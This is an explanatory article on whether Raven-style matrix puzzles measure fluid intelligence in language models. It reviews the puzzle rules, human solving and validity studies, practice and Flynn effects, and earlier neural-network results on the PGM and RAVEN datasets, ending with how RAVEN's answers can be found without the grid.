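# Do Raven-style matrix puzzles measure fluid reasoning in language models?

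## What are Raven's matrices, and what are they meant to measure?

Raven's Progressive Matrices are nonverbal reasoning tests made up of matrix puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of abstract drawings with one cell missing. The test-taker works out the rules that hold across the rows or columns and picks the drawing that completes the grid. Psychologists use the tests to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) calls the matrices "the canonical measure" of it. Researchers have also given puzzles of this kind to language models, sometimes as pictures and sometimes rewritten as text. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) found that GPT-3 outscored the average college student on a text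 version. Researchers still disagree about whether such a score measures fluid intelligence in a model as it does in a person.

### The tests and their rules

Raven's matrices are named after the psychologist John C. Raven. They were first published in 1938 (Hu, Storks and colleagues, 2023, *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models*). A typical item is a three-by-three grid with a blank lower-right cell and eight candidate drawings below it. Only one drawing fits, so a person who guesses will be right about one time in eight.

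*Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for puzzle-generating software, describes three main versions of Raven's matrices. The Standard version is for the general population and has five sets of rising difficulty, which is why the matrices are called "progressive". The Coloured version is for children under 12, older adults and people with learning difficulties, and consists mostly of two-by-two grids with six answer options. The Advanced version is for university students and others of above-average ability, and examiners who use it often consider response time as well as the number of correct answers.

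Many other puzzle sets follow the same plan and can all be called "Raven-style." One of them, the RAVEN dataset, is a large computer-generated collection that appeared in 2019. AI researchers use it heavily, but it is different from the human test, despite the confusingly similar name.

These puzzles all use the same kind of rule. Each drawing has attributes, such as the shape, number, size and shading of its figures, and a rule determines whether and how one attribute changes along a row. Seven rules cover most of the puzzles that researchers have given to language models.

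| Rule | What holds in each row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The attribute keeps the same value | circle, circle, circle |
| Progression | The value rises or falls by a fixed step | one dot, two dots, three dots |
| Distribution of three | The same three values appear in every row, in varying order | circle, square, triangle; in the next row square, triangle, circle |
| Arithmetic | The third value is the sum or difference of the first two | two dots, one dot, three dots |
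| AND | The third cell has only the shapes that both other cells contain | circle and square; square and triangle; square |
| OR | The third cell has every shape that either of the other cells contains | circle and square; square and triangle; all three shapes |
| XOR ("exclusive or") | The third cell has the shapes that exactly one of the other cells contains | circle and square; square and triangle; circle and triangle |

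The three logical rules combine the first two drawings as if they were on transparent sheets, one laid over the other. OR keeps everything, AND keeps only the overlap, and XOR keeps everything except the overlap. Any of the seven rules can also apply down the columns, and some designers apply them along the diagonals.

Designers choose different rules from this list, so two "Raven-style" scores can come from rather different puzzles. The RAVEN dataset uses constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three, and has no logical rules. The Digit Matrices, a text-only set by Webb and colleagues that replaces shapes with digits, include the logical rules but leave out arithmetic. Epifania and colleagues list seventeen rules, including rotation and movement, which are hard to express in digits.

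### A worked example

Here is a puzzle with two rules.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| Row 2 | one square | two triangles | three circles |
| Row 3 | one triangle | two circles | ? |

In each of the first two rows, the number of figures per cell goes from one to two to three, a progression with a step of one. Row 3 begins with one figure and then two, so the missing cell must hold three.

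Shape can be worked out separately from number. Row 1 has a circle, a square and a triangle, in that order. Row 2 has the same three shapes in a new order, which is a distribution of three. Row 3 already has a triangle and a circle, so it needs a square. The answer is three squares. The column gives the same answer, because the two cells above the blank hold three triangles and three circles.

Neither rule is enough by itself. A solver who has found only the number rule cannot choose between three squares, three circles and three triangles. Good wrong options include ones that such a solver might pick. Epifania and colleagues build theirs from four kinds of error that people make on Raven's tests. In a repetition error, the person picks a copy of a cell next to the blank, here perhaps the two circles. In a difference error, they pick something unlike anything in the grid, such as a solid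 black cell. In a wrong-principle error, they follow a rule other than the real ones, for instance by copying the single circle from the far corner. In an incomplete correlate error, they pick an option that differs from the right answer in one feature, such as three squares of the wrong size. This last error is the most informative, because a person who makes it has probably done most of the reasoning.

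Extra rules make items harder for people, though it isn't entirely clear how. An influential theory divides solving an item into *correspondence finding*, which means comparing cells to infer what changes, and *goal management*, which means, for example, keeping the number rule in mind while looking for the shape rule. If failing any step means failing the item, the chances of success at each step should multiply, so someone with an 80% chance of finding one rule and a 50% chance of finding the other would solve the puzzle 40% of the time. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, tested this idea on 633 people of high ability, who took a 26-item matrix test. They compared a multiplying model with an additive one, in which each feature of an item adds a fixed amount to its difficulty, and the additive model matched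 the observed difficulties better. They suggest that the way the figures are drawn mainly affects how hard the correspondences are to find, while the number and complexity of the rules mainly affect the demands on goal management.

So part of the difficulty of a matrix lies in the drawing. Hu and colleagues similarly divide the task into perception (reading off the attributes of each cell) and reasoning (finding the rules and applying them). The worked example above was in words, so the reader could skip the perception step, as can a language model that is given a matrix as text.

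### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The idea of fluid intelligence comes from a 1943 paper by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who reviewed 44 intelligence tests and complained that they relied on verbal material and on the culture of the people who wrote them. He proposed that adults have two kinds of ability, and *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), a history of the theory, reprints his definitions. Fluid ability is "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments", where fundaments are the things being compared. Cattell thought it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". These habits were originally built by fluid ability, but using them no longer takes any insight.

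A child who works out for the first time how to share twelve sweets among four friends uses fluid ability, while an adult who gets the same answer by remembering that twelve divided by four is three uses crystallized ability.

*Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, a study of adolescents, reports that the definitions have changed little since then. Crystallized intelligence is now defined as the ability to apply learned knowledge and skills. Many psychologists place both fluid and crystallized intelligence under a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation among test scores.

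Cattell returned to the theory in 1963, after leaving it alone for twenty years. He analysed the scores of 277 seventh and eighth graders who had taken both traditional intelligence tests and "culture-fair" tests, which avoid schooled knowledge. Using factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated scores, he found two broad dimensions, one that fitted the traditional tests and one that fitted the culture-fair tests. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of test measure partly different things, but weaker evidence about what those things are, because Cattell took the names "fluid" and "crystallized" from his theory, not from the data.

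Brown argues that the idea came from another psychologist, Donald Hebb, who presented it at a 1941 meeting that Cattell attended. He cites letters, including one in which Cattell conceded that Hebb had already stated about two-thirds of the theory. Hebb developed the idea by studying brain surgery patients. One man who had lost his right temporal lobe scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on nonverbal tests. Hebb concluded that adult intelligence combines a direct intellectual power with a "store of solutions" to common problems. He added that learning to solve a problem takes more effort than solving others of the same kind.

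A matrix puzzle looks like a good way to measure the first of Hebb's ingredients. Cattell held that every intelligence test measures some mixture of fluid and crystallized ability, so a test meant to isolate fluid ability should avoid rewarding prior knowledge. A vocabulary test can't do this, because the answers depend on whether a person has met the words before. A matrix puzzle requires no reading or factual knowledge. Its shapes are familiar to nearly everyone, and the grid contains everything needed to find the rule, so two people with very different schooling ought to start closer to level.

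Raven's matrices reduce the need for prior knowledge but don't remove it. A solver still has to count and to see three triangles as three of the same thing. *Does Socio-Economic Status Have Different Impact on Fluid and Crystallized Abilities?* also reports that education and culture influence scores on fluid tests.

The puzzle must also be new to the person solving it. Someone who has seen the answer can recall it, and someone who has practiced XOR puzzles can check for XOR right away. In Hebb's terms, both are drawing on the store. Epifania and colleagues therefore consider it essential to keep test items from circulating widely. Good items take a long time to make by hand, which is a large part of the appeal of generating them by computer.

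### Construct validity

Nobody can observe fluid intelligence directly, so the claim that matrices measure it needs indirect evidence. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well such evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the ability the test is named for. Construct validity is harder to establish than face validity, which only requires that a test appear to measure that ability. Matrices have high face validity because solving them looks and feels like reasoning.

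*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account and illustrates it with an invented test X. Suppose that scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an examiner tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness to anxiety. X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might take failure harder.

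More evidence can help show whether X measures anxiety or ambition. In the invented example, X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible. We would expect this pattern if X measured anxiety but not if it measured ambition, so the correlations together support the anxiety reading, though no single one is decisive.

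Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named the two kinds of evidence used here. Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same ability. Discriminant evidence is a weaker relation to tests of other abilities. People tend to forget the second requirement, but a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other abilities. Their example is an old test of "social intelligence". Its comprehension section correlated only about 0.30 with its memory and vocabulary sections, but 0.48 with the comprehension section of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so it was hardly measuring a separate social ability.

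They also warned that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Two picture tests may agree because both require reasoning, or only because both require careful looking. For matrices, the most persuasive convergent evidence would be a strong correlation with reasoning tests in a very different format, such as number series or verbal analogies. The discriminant evidence would be a weaker correlation with tests of pure knowledge, such as vocabulary.

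AI researchers have begun to borrow these ideas, but have found them awkward to apply. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard test sets for AI. They point out that psychologists can check a new test against an older one that has already been validated. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so a new benchmark may agree closely with another that is itself invalid.

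Construct validation is supposed to find out whether a given string of symbols calls on fluid intelligence in a given solver. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that their text and picture matrices measure the same construct because fluid intelligence is, by definition, independent of the form a problem takes. This seems too quick, because the definition describes the ability and doesn't establish that a particular solver uses it on both kinds of matrix.

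Applying the word "construct" to language models is a further difficulty, because Cronbach and Meehl define it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The evidence for any reading of a matrix score also comes from people. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving human tests to AI systems, compares the situation to clipping a pulse monitor onto a robot, which may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, since we know that robots lack a pulse but do not know that language models lack fluid reasoning. Still, anyone who interprets a model's score the way we interpret a person's needs separate evidence for doing so, because the decades of testing behind that interpretation were done on people.

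### Language models and the problem of novelty

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that its developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these values, and OpenAI trained its base version on more than 400 billion tokens of text, largely from the web. Further training, partly on human feedback, then made it better at responding to requests. Researchers give such a model a matrix by writing the puzzle out as text, and the model answers by continuing that text one token at a time. A vision-language model also takes images, so it can receive the grid as a picture. In most of these experiments the model gets no practice on matrices beforehand, which researchers call "zero-shot" testing.

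That phrase can mislead, because nobody knows exactly what the model has already practised on. An examiner can keep a test booklet locked up and ask a person whether they have seen it before. But a model's training text is too large for anyone to read through, and *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) makes the general point that such text includes psychological tests and descriptions of how people answer them. The model may then give whatever answer that literature makes likely, and it may have stored far more solutions than the adult Hebb described.

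Generating fresh puzzles helps, up to a point. Webb and colleagues built the Digit Matrices for this purpose and describe them as "guaranteed to be novel for both humans and LLMs". That claim is reasonable for the individual puzzles but harder to defend for the rules, which deliberately follow those of Raven's Standard version and which psychologists have been explaining in print for decades. College students also already know rules such as counting up by one, so for both students and models, the new part has to be working out which rules apply in a particular grid.

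A solver could solve even a new grid in more than one way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) contrast general abstract reasoning with procedures that depend on a problem's similarity to something in the training data. Both can produce the right answer on a familiar-looking puzzle, so the score can't distinguish them. Lewis and Mitchell therefore altered the puzzles in ways that should preserve the reasoning required but make a match in the training text unlikely, such as moving the blank away from the lower-right corner or replacing the digits with other symbols. A solver that relies on similarity should do worse on the altered puzzles, while one that has grasped the rules should do about as well as before.

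## How strong is the evidence that they measure fluid intelligence in people?

Two kinds of evidence, both fairly strong, suggest that matrix puzzles measure fluid intelligence in people. Researchers have watched people solve the puzzles and have compared their matrix scores with their scores on other tests. But people's matrix scores can rise more than their reasoning improves, which matters a great deal when interpreting the score of a language model that may have seen thousands of these puzzles.

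### How people solve a matrix

*What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) gives the best-known account and introduced the two-process theory that Preuß and Preckel later tested. Twelve university students talked aloud as they worked through 34 problems from Raven's Advanced matrices, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. Another 22 students solved 40 Raven problems in silence and explained each answer after giving it.

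The students worked in small steps. In the worked example above, whose answer was three squares, a typical student would compare the first two cells of the top row, then the second and third, and conclude that the number goes up by one. They would then go back over the row to find the rule for shape. They would check both rules against the second row, apply them to the third, and look for the result among the options.

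The timing fits this description. On puzzles with two rules, students stated the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later. On puzzles with three rules, the gaps grew to about 24 seconds. The eye movements fit too. Students scanned whole rows about 7 times on one-rule puzzles and 25 times on three-rule puzzles, but each back-and-forth glance between two cells stayed the same length. So people seem to handle a harder puzzle by taking more steps, not bigger ones. (These figures come from only a handful of puzzles.)

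Strong and weak solvers both worked this way, so the method can't explain why some people do better. Carpenter and colleagues attribute the differences to the ability to find abstract relations and to goal management, which depends on working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). The students got about 16% of one-rule puzzles wrong, but 59% of those with three or four rules. In about half of the errors on puzzles with several rules, the student hadn't mentioned one or more of the relevant attributes or rules.

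### Two programs that match students

Carpenter and colleagues then wrote two computer programs to test whether their account was sufficient. The first, FAIRAVEN, consists of 121 if-then instructions. It compares neighbouring cells, matches the pattern of similarities and differences to one of a few stored rules, and uses the rules to build the missing cell. It solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student, and mostly failed on the problems that students found hard.

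FAIRAVEN failed for three reasons:

- It insisted on finding a partner for every figure in every cell. This ruled out puzzles in which each figure appears in two cells of a row and is missing from the third, which is another way of describing the XOR rule.
- It assumed that figures with the same name go together, and it couldn't backtrack when that guess led nowhere.
- It pursued all the rules at once, and with three or four rules the bookkeeping became unmanageable.

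The second program, BETTERAVEN, can match a figure with nothing, includes the XOR-like rule, and has a "goal monitor" that makes it work on one rule at a time and backtrack from dead ends. It solved 32 of the 34 problems, about as many as the best student. When the researchers removed the XOR-like rule, its score fell back to 23. When they instead made its rules and goals share a limited memory, it solved 11 fewer problems with room for three rules, but only 4 fewer with room for five.

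This is good evidence that the two abilities are enough to produce the students' pattern of scores. It is weaker evidence that people differ for the same reasons as the programs, partly because the researchers designed the programs around the same twelve students whose scores they were matching. Fox and Mitchum (2013), in *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests*, also point out that BETTERAVEN's advantage consists entirely of extra instructions, so on that reading it has more know-how rather than more mental capacity. The damaged versions suggest that capacity also matters, at least for a program built this way.

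The memory half of the theory has a more direct problem. If extra rules are hard because they fill up working memory, people with good working memory should have their biggest advantage on puzzles with many rules. But Unsworth and Engle found in 2005 that working memory helped about equally on easy and hard items.

The programs also skipped two parts of the task. They received a symbolic description of each cell instead of a drawing, and they were given the possible rules, so they only had to recognise which ones applied. Carpenter and colleagues defend the first shortcut by noting that matrix scores correlate highly with scores on non-visual tests, which suggests that seeing the figures is not what separates strong from weak solvers. If they are right, a matrix written as text keeps most of what makes the test informative about people. The second shortcut is harder to justify, because working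 out an unfamiliar rule is close to the definition of fluid intelligence. Carpenter and colleagues argue that nearly all the students already knew the easier rules, but they concede that BETTERAVEN falls far short of the full human ability to come up with new ones.

### How the scores relate to other tests

In 1983, Marshalek, Lohman and Snow gave 241 high school students many different ability tests, including Raven's matrices. They drew a map of the results, placing two tests close together if the same students tended to do well on both. Raven's matrices were near the centre, along with other complex reasoning tests such as letter series, in which the test-taker continues a sequence of letters. Simple tests were near the edge, in separate clusters for words, numbers and pictures. Other data sets gave very similar maps.

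The same students do well on matrix puzzles and letter series, which is the kind of convergent evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for. A letter series has no shapes in it, so looking carefully at shapes can't easily explain why they do well on both.

The correlations vary with the comparison test and the people who take it. Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta (*An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices*, 2025) analysed the scores of 765 military recruits on the Abstract Reasoning Test, a set of matrices built from Carpenter and colleagues' list of rules. Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn (*How Knowing the Rules Affects Solving the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices Test*, 2015) gave 26 of the Advanced items to secondary school pupils in Frankfurt. The table shows some of the correlations from these studies.

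| Matrix test | Compared with | People | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's Advanced | Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 45 students | 0.77 | Carpenter and colleagues |
| Abstract Reasoning Test | A broad battery of ability tests | 765 recruits | 0.51 | Lozano and colleagues |
| 26 Advanced items | Working-memory tasks | 292 pupils | 0.46 | Loesche, first experiment |
| 26 Advanced items | Working-memory tasks | 169 pupils | 0.68 | Loesche, second experiment |
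| 26 Advanced items | Predicting which circle will light up next | 169 pupils | 0.57 | Loesche, second experiment |

The first row is surprising. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Carpenter and colleagues taught the students a winning strategy beforehand, so they had little left to discover and only had to keep track of a growing number of subgoals. Yet their errors predicted their matrix scores about as well as taking the matrix test a second time would have. This supports the idea that goal management matters, but it also makes it less clear how much of a matrix score reflects finding rules. With only 45 people in the sample, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.87, and the observed correlation fell to 0.57 when the researchers left out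 the low scorers.

The last two rows raise the same worry. Matrix scores correlated at least as strongly with the memory tasks as with predicting the next circle. Predicting the circle seems much closer to matrix reasoning than remembering digits does, because the pupil has to discover a hidden rule.

### A strong but impure measure

Carroll (1993, quoted by Loesche) judged Raven's matrices a good measure of both the general factor and fluid intelligence. He was less sure how far they also measure two narrower abilities, induction and visualization. *Searching for G* (Garcia-Garzon, Abad and Garrido, 2019) found that the last twelve items of the Standard version measure essentially one dimension under an appropriate statistical model, and measure it reliably. This strengthens the evidence, but that dimension may not be pure fluid intelligence.

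The correlations suggest that matrix scores don't measure fluid intelligence alone. The recruits' matrix scores and their scores on the broad battery shared about a quarter of their variation, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Some of the rest is measurement error, since a person's score varies between sittings. The remainder presumably includes skill with shapes, familiarity with puzzles and willingness to keep going. Working memory also contributes, and *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities* (2014) estimates that it shares around half of its variation with fluid intelligence. A 2005 meta-analysis by Ackerman and colleagues found an average correlation between working memory and intelligence of about 0.50, which would make the overlap only a quarter.

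The discriminant evidence, which concerns whether the matrices measure something distinct from other abilities, is weaker. A clinical study, *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* (2022), found a correlation of 0.73 between Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test. It attributes this to general intelligence, which is reasonable, and illness may also have lowered some patients' scores on both tests. Still, a correlation that high makes it hard to say that the matrices were measuring fluid intelligence in particular.

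So a matrix score is good evidence of how well someone reasons compared with other people, but weaker evidence of fluid intelligence specifically. All these correlations describe differences among people. For example, someone who does better than their classmates on matrices will probably do better on letter series too. Equivalent evidence for language models would have to come from comparing many models on many tests.

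### What practice and teaching change

The same rules recur throughout Raven's matrices, so people get some practice with them during the test. Lozano and colleagues found few signs that the recruits learned the rules as they worked through 34 items. Progression got easier with practice for everyone, but adding and subtracting figures got easier for only 19% of the recruits. Several other rules became harder, perhaps because people were getting tired or bored. None of the statistical models fitted the data well, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but people don't seem to learn much from a single sitting without feedback.

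Telling people the rules has a much larger effect. In their first experiment, Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn showed about half of 644 pupils a video of less than seven minutes that explained five rules, such as "progress" and "one of each". The others watched a video with the standard instructions and had more time to practise. The pupils who were taught the rules solved an average of 11.9 of the 26 items and the others solved 9.6, a difference of about half a standard deviation, or nearly eight points on an IQ scale. A third experiment, with 393 pupils, found almost the same gain. The second, with 366, found no clear difference at first, but found a gain of about 1.5 items once the researchers matched the groups on working memory. They suspect that cramped rooms and copying obscured the effect.

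The taught pupils' matrix scores rose by the equivalent of eight IQ points in seven minutes, which is too fast for a rise in fluid intelligence. They improved because someone had done part of the work of solving the puzzles for them.

Working memory still predicted the taught pupils' scores at least as well as it predicted the untaught pupils' scores, and in two of the three experiments it predicted them better. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.46 for untaught pupils and 0.62 for taught pupils. One explanation is that people who already know the rules mainly have to keep track of them, so the test becomes a purer measure of goal management. The second experiment complicates this explanation, because pupils' ability to discover hidden rules predicted their matrix scores equally well whether or not they had watched the teaching video.

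Training can make the test more valid. Carpenter and colleagues describe a study by Larson, Alderton and Kaupp of 425 Navy recruits. Weak solvers often start from the answer options and eliminate the unlikely ones, and among low scorers the correlation between matrices and a broad aptitude test was only 0.08. It rose to 0.43 when the matrices were presented in a training program that discouraged such shortcuts. Training made no difference for high scorers. So how well the test measures reasoning can differ between groups, depending on how people approach the puzzles.

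A language model is more like the taught pupils than the untaught ones, because its training text may include explanations of the rules and many solved examples. Its score is therefore probably most fairly compared with those of people who have learned the rules. A model that does well may, like BETTERAVEN, be good at recognising and applying known rules without being good at finding new ones.

We also don't know how much a very large amount of practice would help a person. Lozano and colleagues' participants saw only 34 items and never learned whether their answers were right. Carpenter and colleagues expected extensive practice to make goal management routine and the puzzles easier. There is also some evidence that people reuse earlier solutions. Harrison, Shipstead and Engle gave people pairs of items with the same rules and found that working memory predicted success better on the second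 item than on the first. They suggest that people with good working memory were recalling how they had solved the first. An earlier study by Wiley and colleagues suggested the opposite, that working memory matters more when a rule is new, so the question is still open. If Harrison and colleagues are right, memory for past solutions contributes to human scores too, and finding that a model draws on familiar puzzles would not by itself show that it solves them differently from people.

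### Gains between generations

Average scores on intelligence tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) reports gains of two to four IQ points per decade, about twice as large on fluid tests as on crystallized ones. This difference is surprising if matrix puzzles depend little on learning, because their scores should then change least when schools and culture change.

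Fox and Mitchum think the explanation is that people born more recently have learned not to take the figures in analogies at face value. In easy matrices, the figures that correspond look alike or sit in the same position. In harder ones, figures that look different and sit in different places play the same role, as in an XOR puzzle where the only thing the figures share is that each appears twice in its row. Fox and Mitchum remark that this idea is as familiar as pairing socks, but it is hard to think of looking for it.

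To test this, Fox and Mitchum compared 2,256 young British adults from around 1961 with 1,611 more recent students from several countries. The two groups solved almost the same share of the Advanced items, 60% and 63%, but not the same items. The recent students did better mainly where the matching figures were dissimilar. Dissimilarity had a correlation of 0.60 with the size of the gain, after allowing for the number of rules, which made almost no difference. The groups also differed in nationality and in the proportion of men, which could have affected the comparison, but the pattern matches the prediction.

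Fox and Mitchum then asked whether the same total score means the same thing in both generations. This requires measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to the ability in the same way in every group compared. They looked at which wrong answers people chose, since a wrong option can still get some of the rules right. Among 223 people, those born around 1940 had typically worked out more rules than younger people with the same score. They seem to have lost points differently, by failing to see abstract matches rather than by losing track of rules. The effect was modest, and the older group had an average age of 73, so ageing could be part of the explanation. But in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014), Fox and Mitchum compared generations at the same age on letter-series and word-series tests and again reported that invariance failed.

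Other studies also suggest that the gains are not simply a rise in general ability. *To g or Not to g?* (2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that the gains on subtests were not proportional to how strongly each subtest reflects the general factor. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the general factor became weaker. However, *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall in German students' scores on reasoning with figures. Measurement invariance held in that study, which makes it more likely that the students' reasoning had really declined.

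A language model learns largely from the writing of the higher-scoring generations, so it may well pick up their habit of looking past the surface of a problem. That would be a real and useful skill, but people seem to acquire it from their culture, and a fluid test was supposed to exclude the influence of culture. If the same score can mean different things for two people born fifty years apart, it would be rash to assume that it means the same thing for a person and a language model.

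## How did earlier computer programs solve matrices, and what did their success show?

Programs solved matrix puzzles long before language models existed, and by 2019 one had outscored people on the RAVEN dataset. That success turned out to be weak evidence of reasoning, because some networks could learn to pick the right answer without seeing the grid, and others failed when the puzzles differed from the ones they had trained on.

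### Rules or images

In 1974 the psychologist Earl Hunt described two algorithms for Raven's matrices. One worked on the drawings as images, and the other matched them to stored rules. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trace a long history of programs of each kind. FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN are rule-matching programs.

Image-based programs store each cell as pixels. They try a fixed set of operations, such as rotating a drawing or laying one drawing over another, and measure how closely the result matches the other cells. They don't have to name shapes or count anything. Yang and Kunda report that this works well on Raven's items, and that people seem to use mental images on them too. So even among hand-built programs, the same right answer could come from applying a rule about shapes or from comparing pixels.

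In both cases, a programmer had to supply the rules or operations. Neural networks could instead learn from solved examples, but they needed a great many, and Raven's Standard test has only 60 items. Human writers could not produce enough, since they may have to discard up to half of their drafts. In 1986 Hornke and Habon hired university students to make matrices by following written instructions, which produced 648. Training a network took thousands or even millions of matrices, so researchers wrote programs to generate them.

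### PGM and the limits of practice

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a set of 1.2 million training puzzles and another 200,000 test puzzles from the AI company DeepMind. The generator builds each puzzle from one to four of 29 possible combinations of a rule, a type of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute. For example, "progression, shape, colour" means that the shade of the shapes changes steadily in one direction. The generator then chooses the exact values and draws the picture. It can also vary the unused attributes at random as a distraction.

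The network receives the eight visible cells and the eight options as pixels and scores each option. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal values so that the right option scores higher. The basic version of this training doesn't include the rules, so the network learns whatever helps it choose correctly, which may not be the rule the designer had in mind.

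Standard image-recognition networks did poorly. The best of them, ResNet-50, got 42.0% of the test puzzles right, compared with 12.5% for guessing. DeepMind's WReN, which compares cells two at a time, reached 62.6%. Two years later, *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) reported 98.0% for a related network.

The test puzzles behind the 98% score on PGM used the same combinations and range of values as the training puzzles, so the score is weaker evidence of mastery than it would be on a human test. Barrett and colleagues also made harder versions, in which they left something out of the training set and then tested the network on it. The table gives WReN's scores on both kinds of test.

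| What the training puzzles left out | Familiar kind | With the missing element |
|---|---|---|
| Every second value of size and shade | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Some pairings of familiar combinations | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Some combinations of rule, object and attribute | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| The upper half of the range of sizes and shades | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Any rule about the shade of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

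WReN did fairly well on values between those in its training data. It did no better than chance when rules applied to the shade of shapes, although it had trained on the same rules applied to the shade of lines. The network that scored 98.0% on ordinary puzzles fell to 14.9% when the sizes and shades came from outside its training range, according to a survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2022), *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning*.

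WReN probably detected something like the intended rules, but in a form tied to the drawings it had trained on. When Barrett and colleagues also trained it to identify the rules, objects and attributes in each puzzle, its score on the ordinary puzzles rose to 76.9%. It then chose the right option 86.8% of the time when it had identified the rules correctly, but only 32.1% of the time when it had not. The extra training didn't help with sizes and shades outside the training range, where its score was 15.5%.

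Perception was also part of the trouble. On puzzles with a single rule, WReN scored 80.1% when the rule was about the number of shapes, but 26.4% when it was about their size. A network that can't reliably tell sizes apart will fail a size puzzle however well it reasons.

Barrett and colleagues argue that a person who could apply XOR to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. This is a plausible guess. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) points out that researchers lacked human results on the same tests of generalisation, which makes the networks' failures harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues concede that people have limits too, since someone might not know what XOR of two sizes would mean.

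They did try 18 of the puzzles informally on people. Those with a lot of experience of such tests could score above 80%, while newcomers often struggled. Yang and Kunda comment that this looks like the result of a test of crystallized intelligence. I think the same applies to the networks, because a high score after a million practice puzzles mostly measures the effect of practice.

### How the RAVEN dataset is built

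The RAVEN dataset followed in 2019 with 70,000 puzzles, 42,000 of them for training. Its generator first picks one of seven layouts, which determine where figures can go inside a cell. Three layouts are a single figure in the centre, a two-by-two grid and a three-by-three grid. The other four have two parts, such as a left and a right figure, or a small figure inside a large one, and each part follows its own rules.

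The generator then assigns four rules to each part. One covers either the number of figures or their positions, and the others cover shape, size and shade. A puzzle therefore has four or eight rules, with an average of 6.29, compared with 1.37 in PGM. The real difference is smaller, because RAVEN counts "constant" as a rule and PGM does not. RAVEN's figures can also differ in orientation, which follows no rule and is only a distraction.

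Each attribute works like a number. Hu and colleagues explain that shape corresponds to the number of sides, so triangle, square, pentagon is a progression. Arithmetic can also apply to positions, where it acts on the set of filled places instead of a quantity. Yang and Kunda, who inspected the generator's code, therefore count arithmetic on positions as a logical rule like OR, although RAVEN's own list of rules has no logical ones.

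In the last row of an invented puzzle with one figure per cell, the first cell holds a medium black triangle and the second a medium white square. Suppose the two rows above show that shape follows a progression, size is constant, and each row contains one white, one grey and one black figure. The missing cell must then hold a medium grey pentagon.

### Finding the answer without the grid

RAVEN creates each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer, to catch solvers who have missed a rule.

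The middle column of this table lists options made that way for the invented puzzle, and the last column lists options made by a later method, described below.

| Option | Original RAVEN method | I-RAVEN method |
|---|---|---|
| A | medium grey triangle | medium grey triangle |
| B | large grey pentagon | large grey pentagon |
| C | medium black pentagon | medium black pentagon |
| D | medium grey pentagon | medium grey pentagon |
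| E | medium grey circle | large grey triangle |
| F | small grey pentagon | medium black triangle |
| G | medium white pentagon | large black pentagon |
| H | medium grey square | large black triangle |

You can find the answer without the grid by counting the values in the middle column. Five of the eight options are pentagons, six are medium and six are grey. Combining the most common values gives a medium grey pentagon, which is option D, the right answer. This works because every wrong option is the right answer with one value changed, so the right answer's values are usually in the majority.

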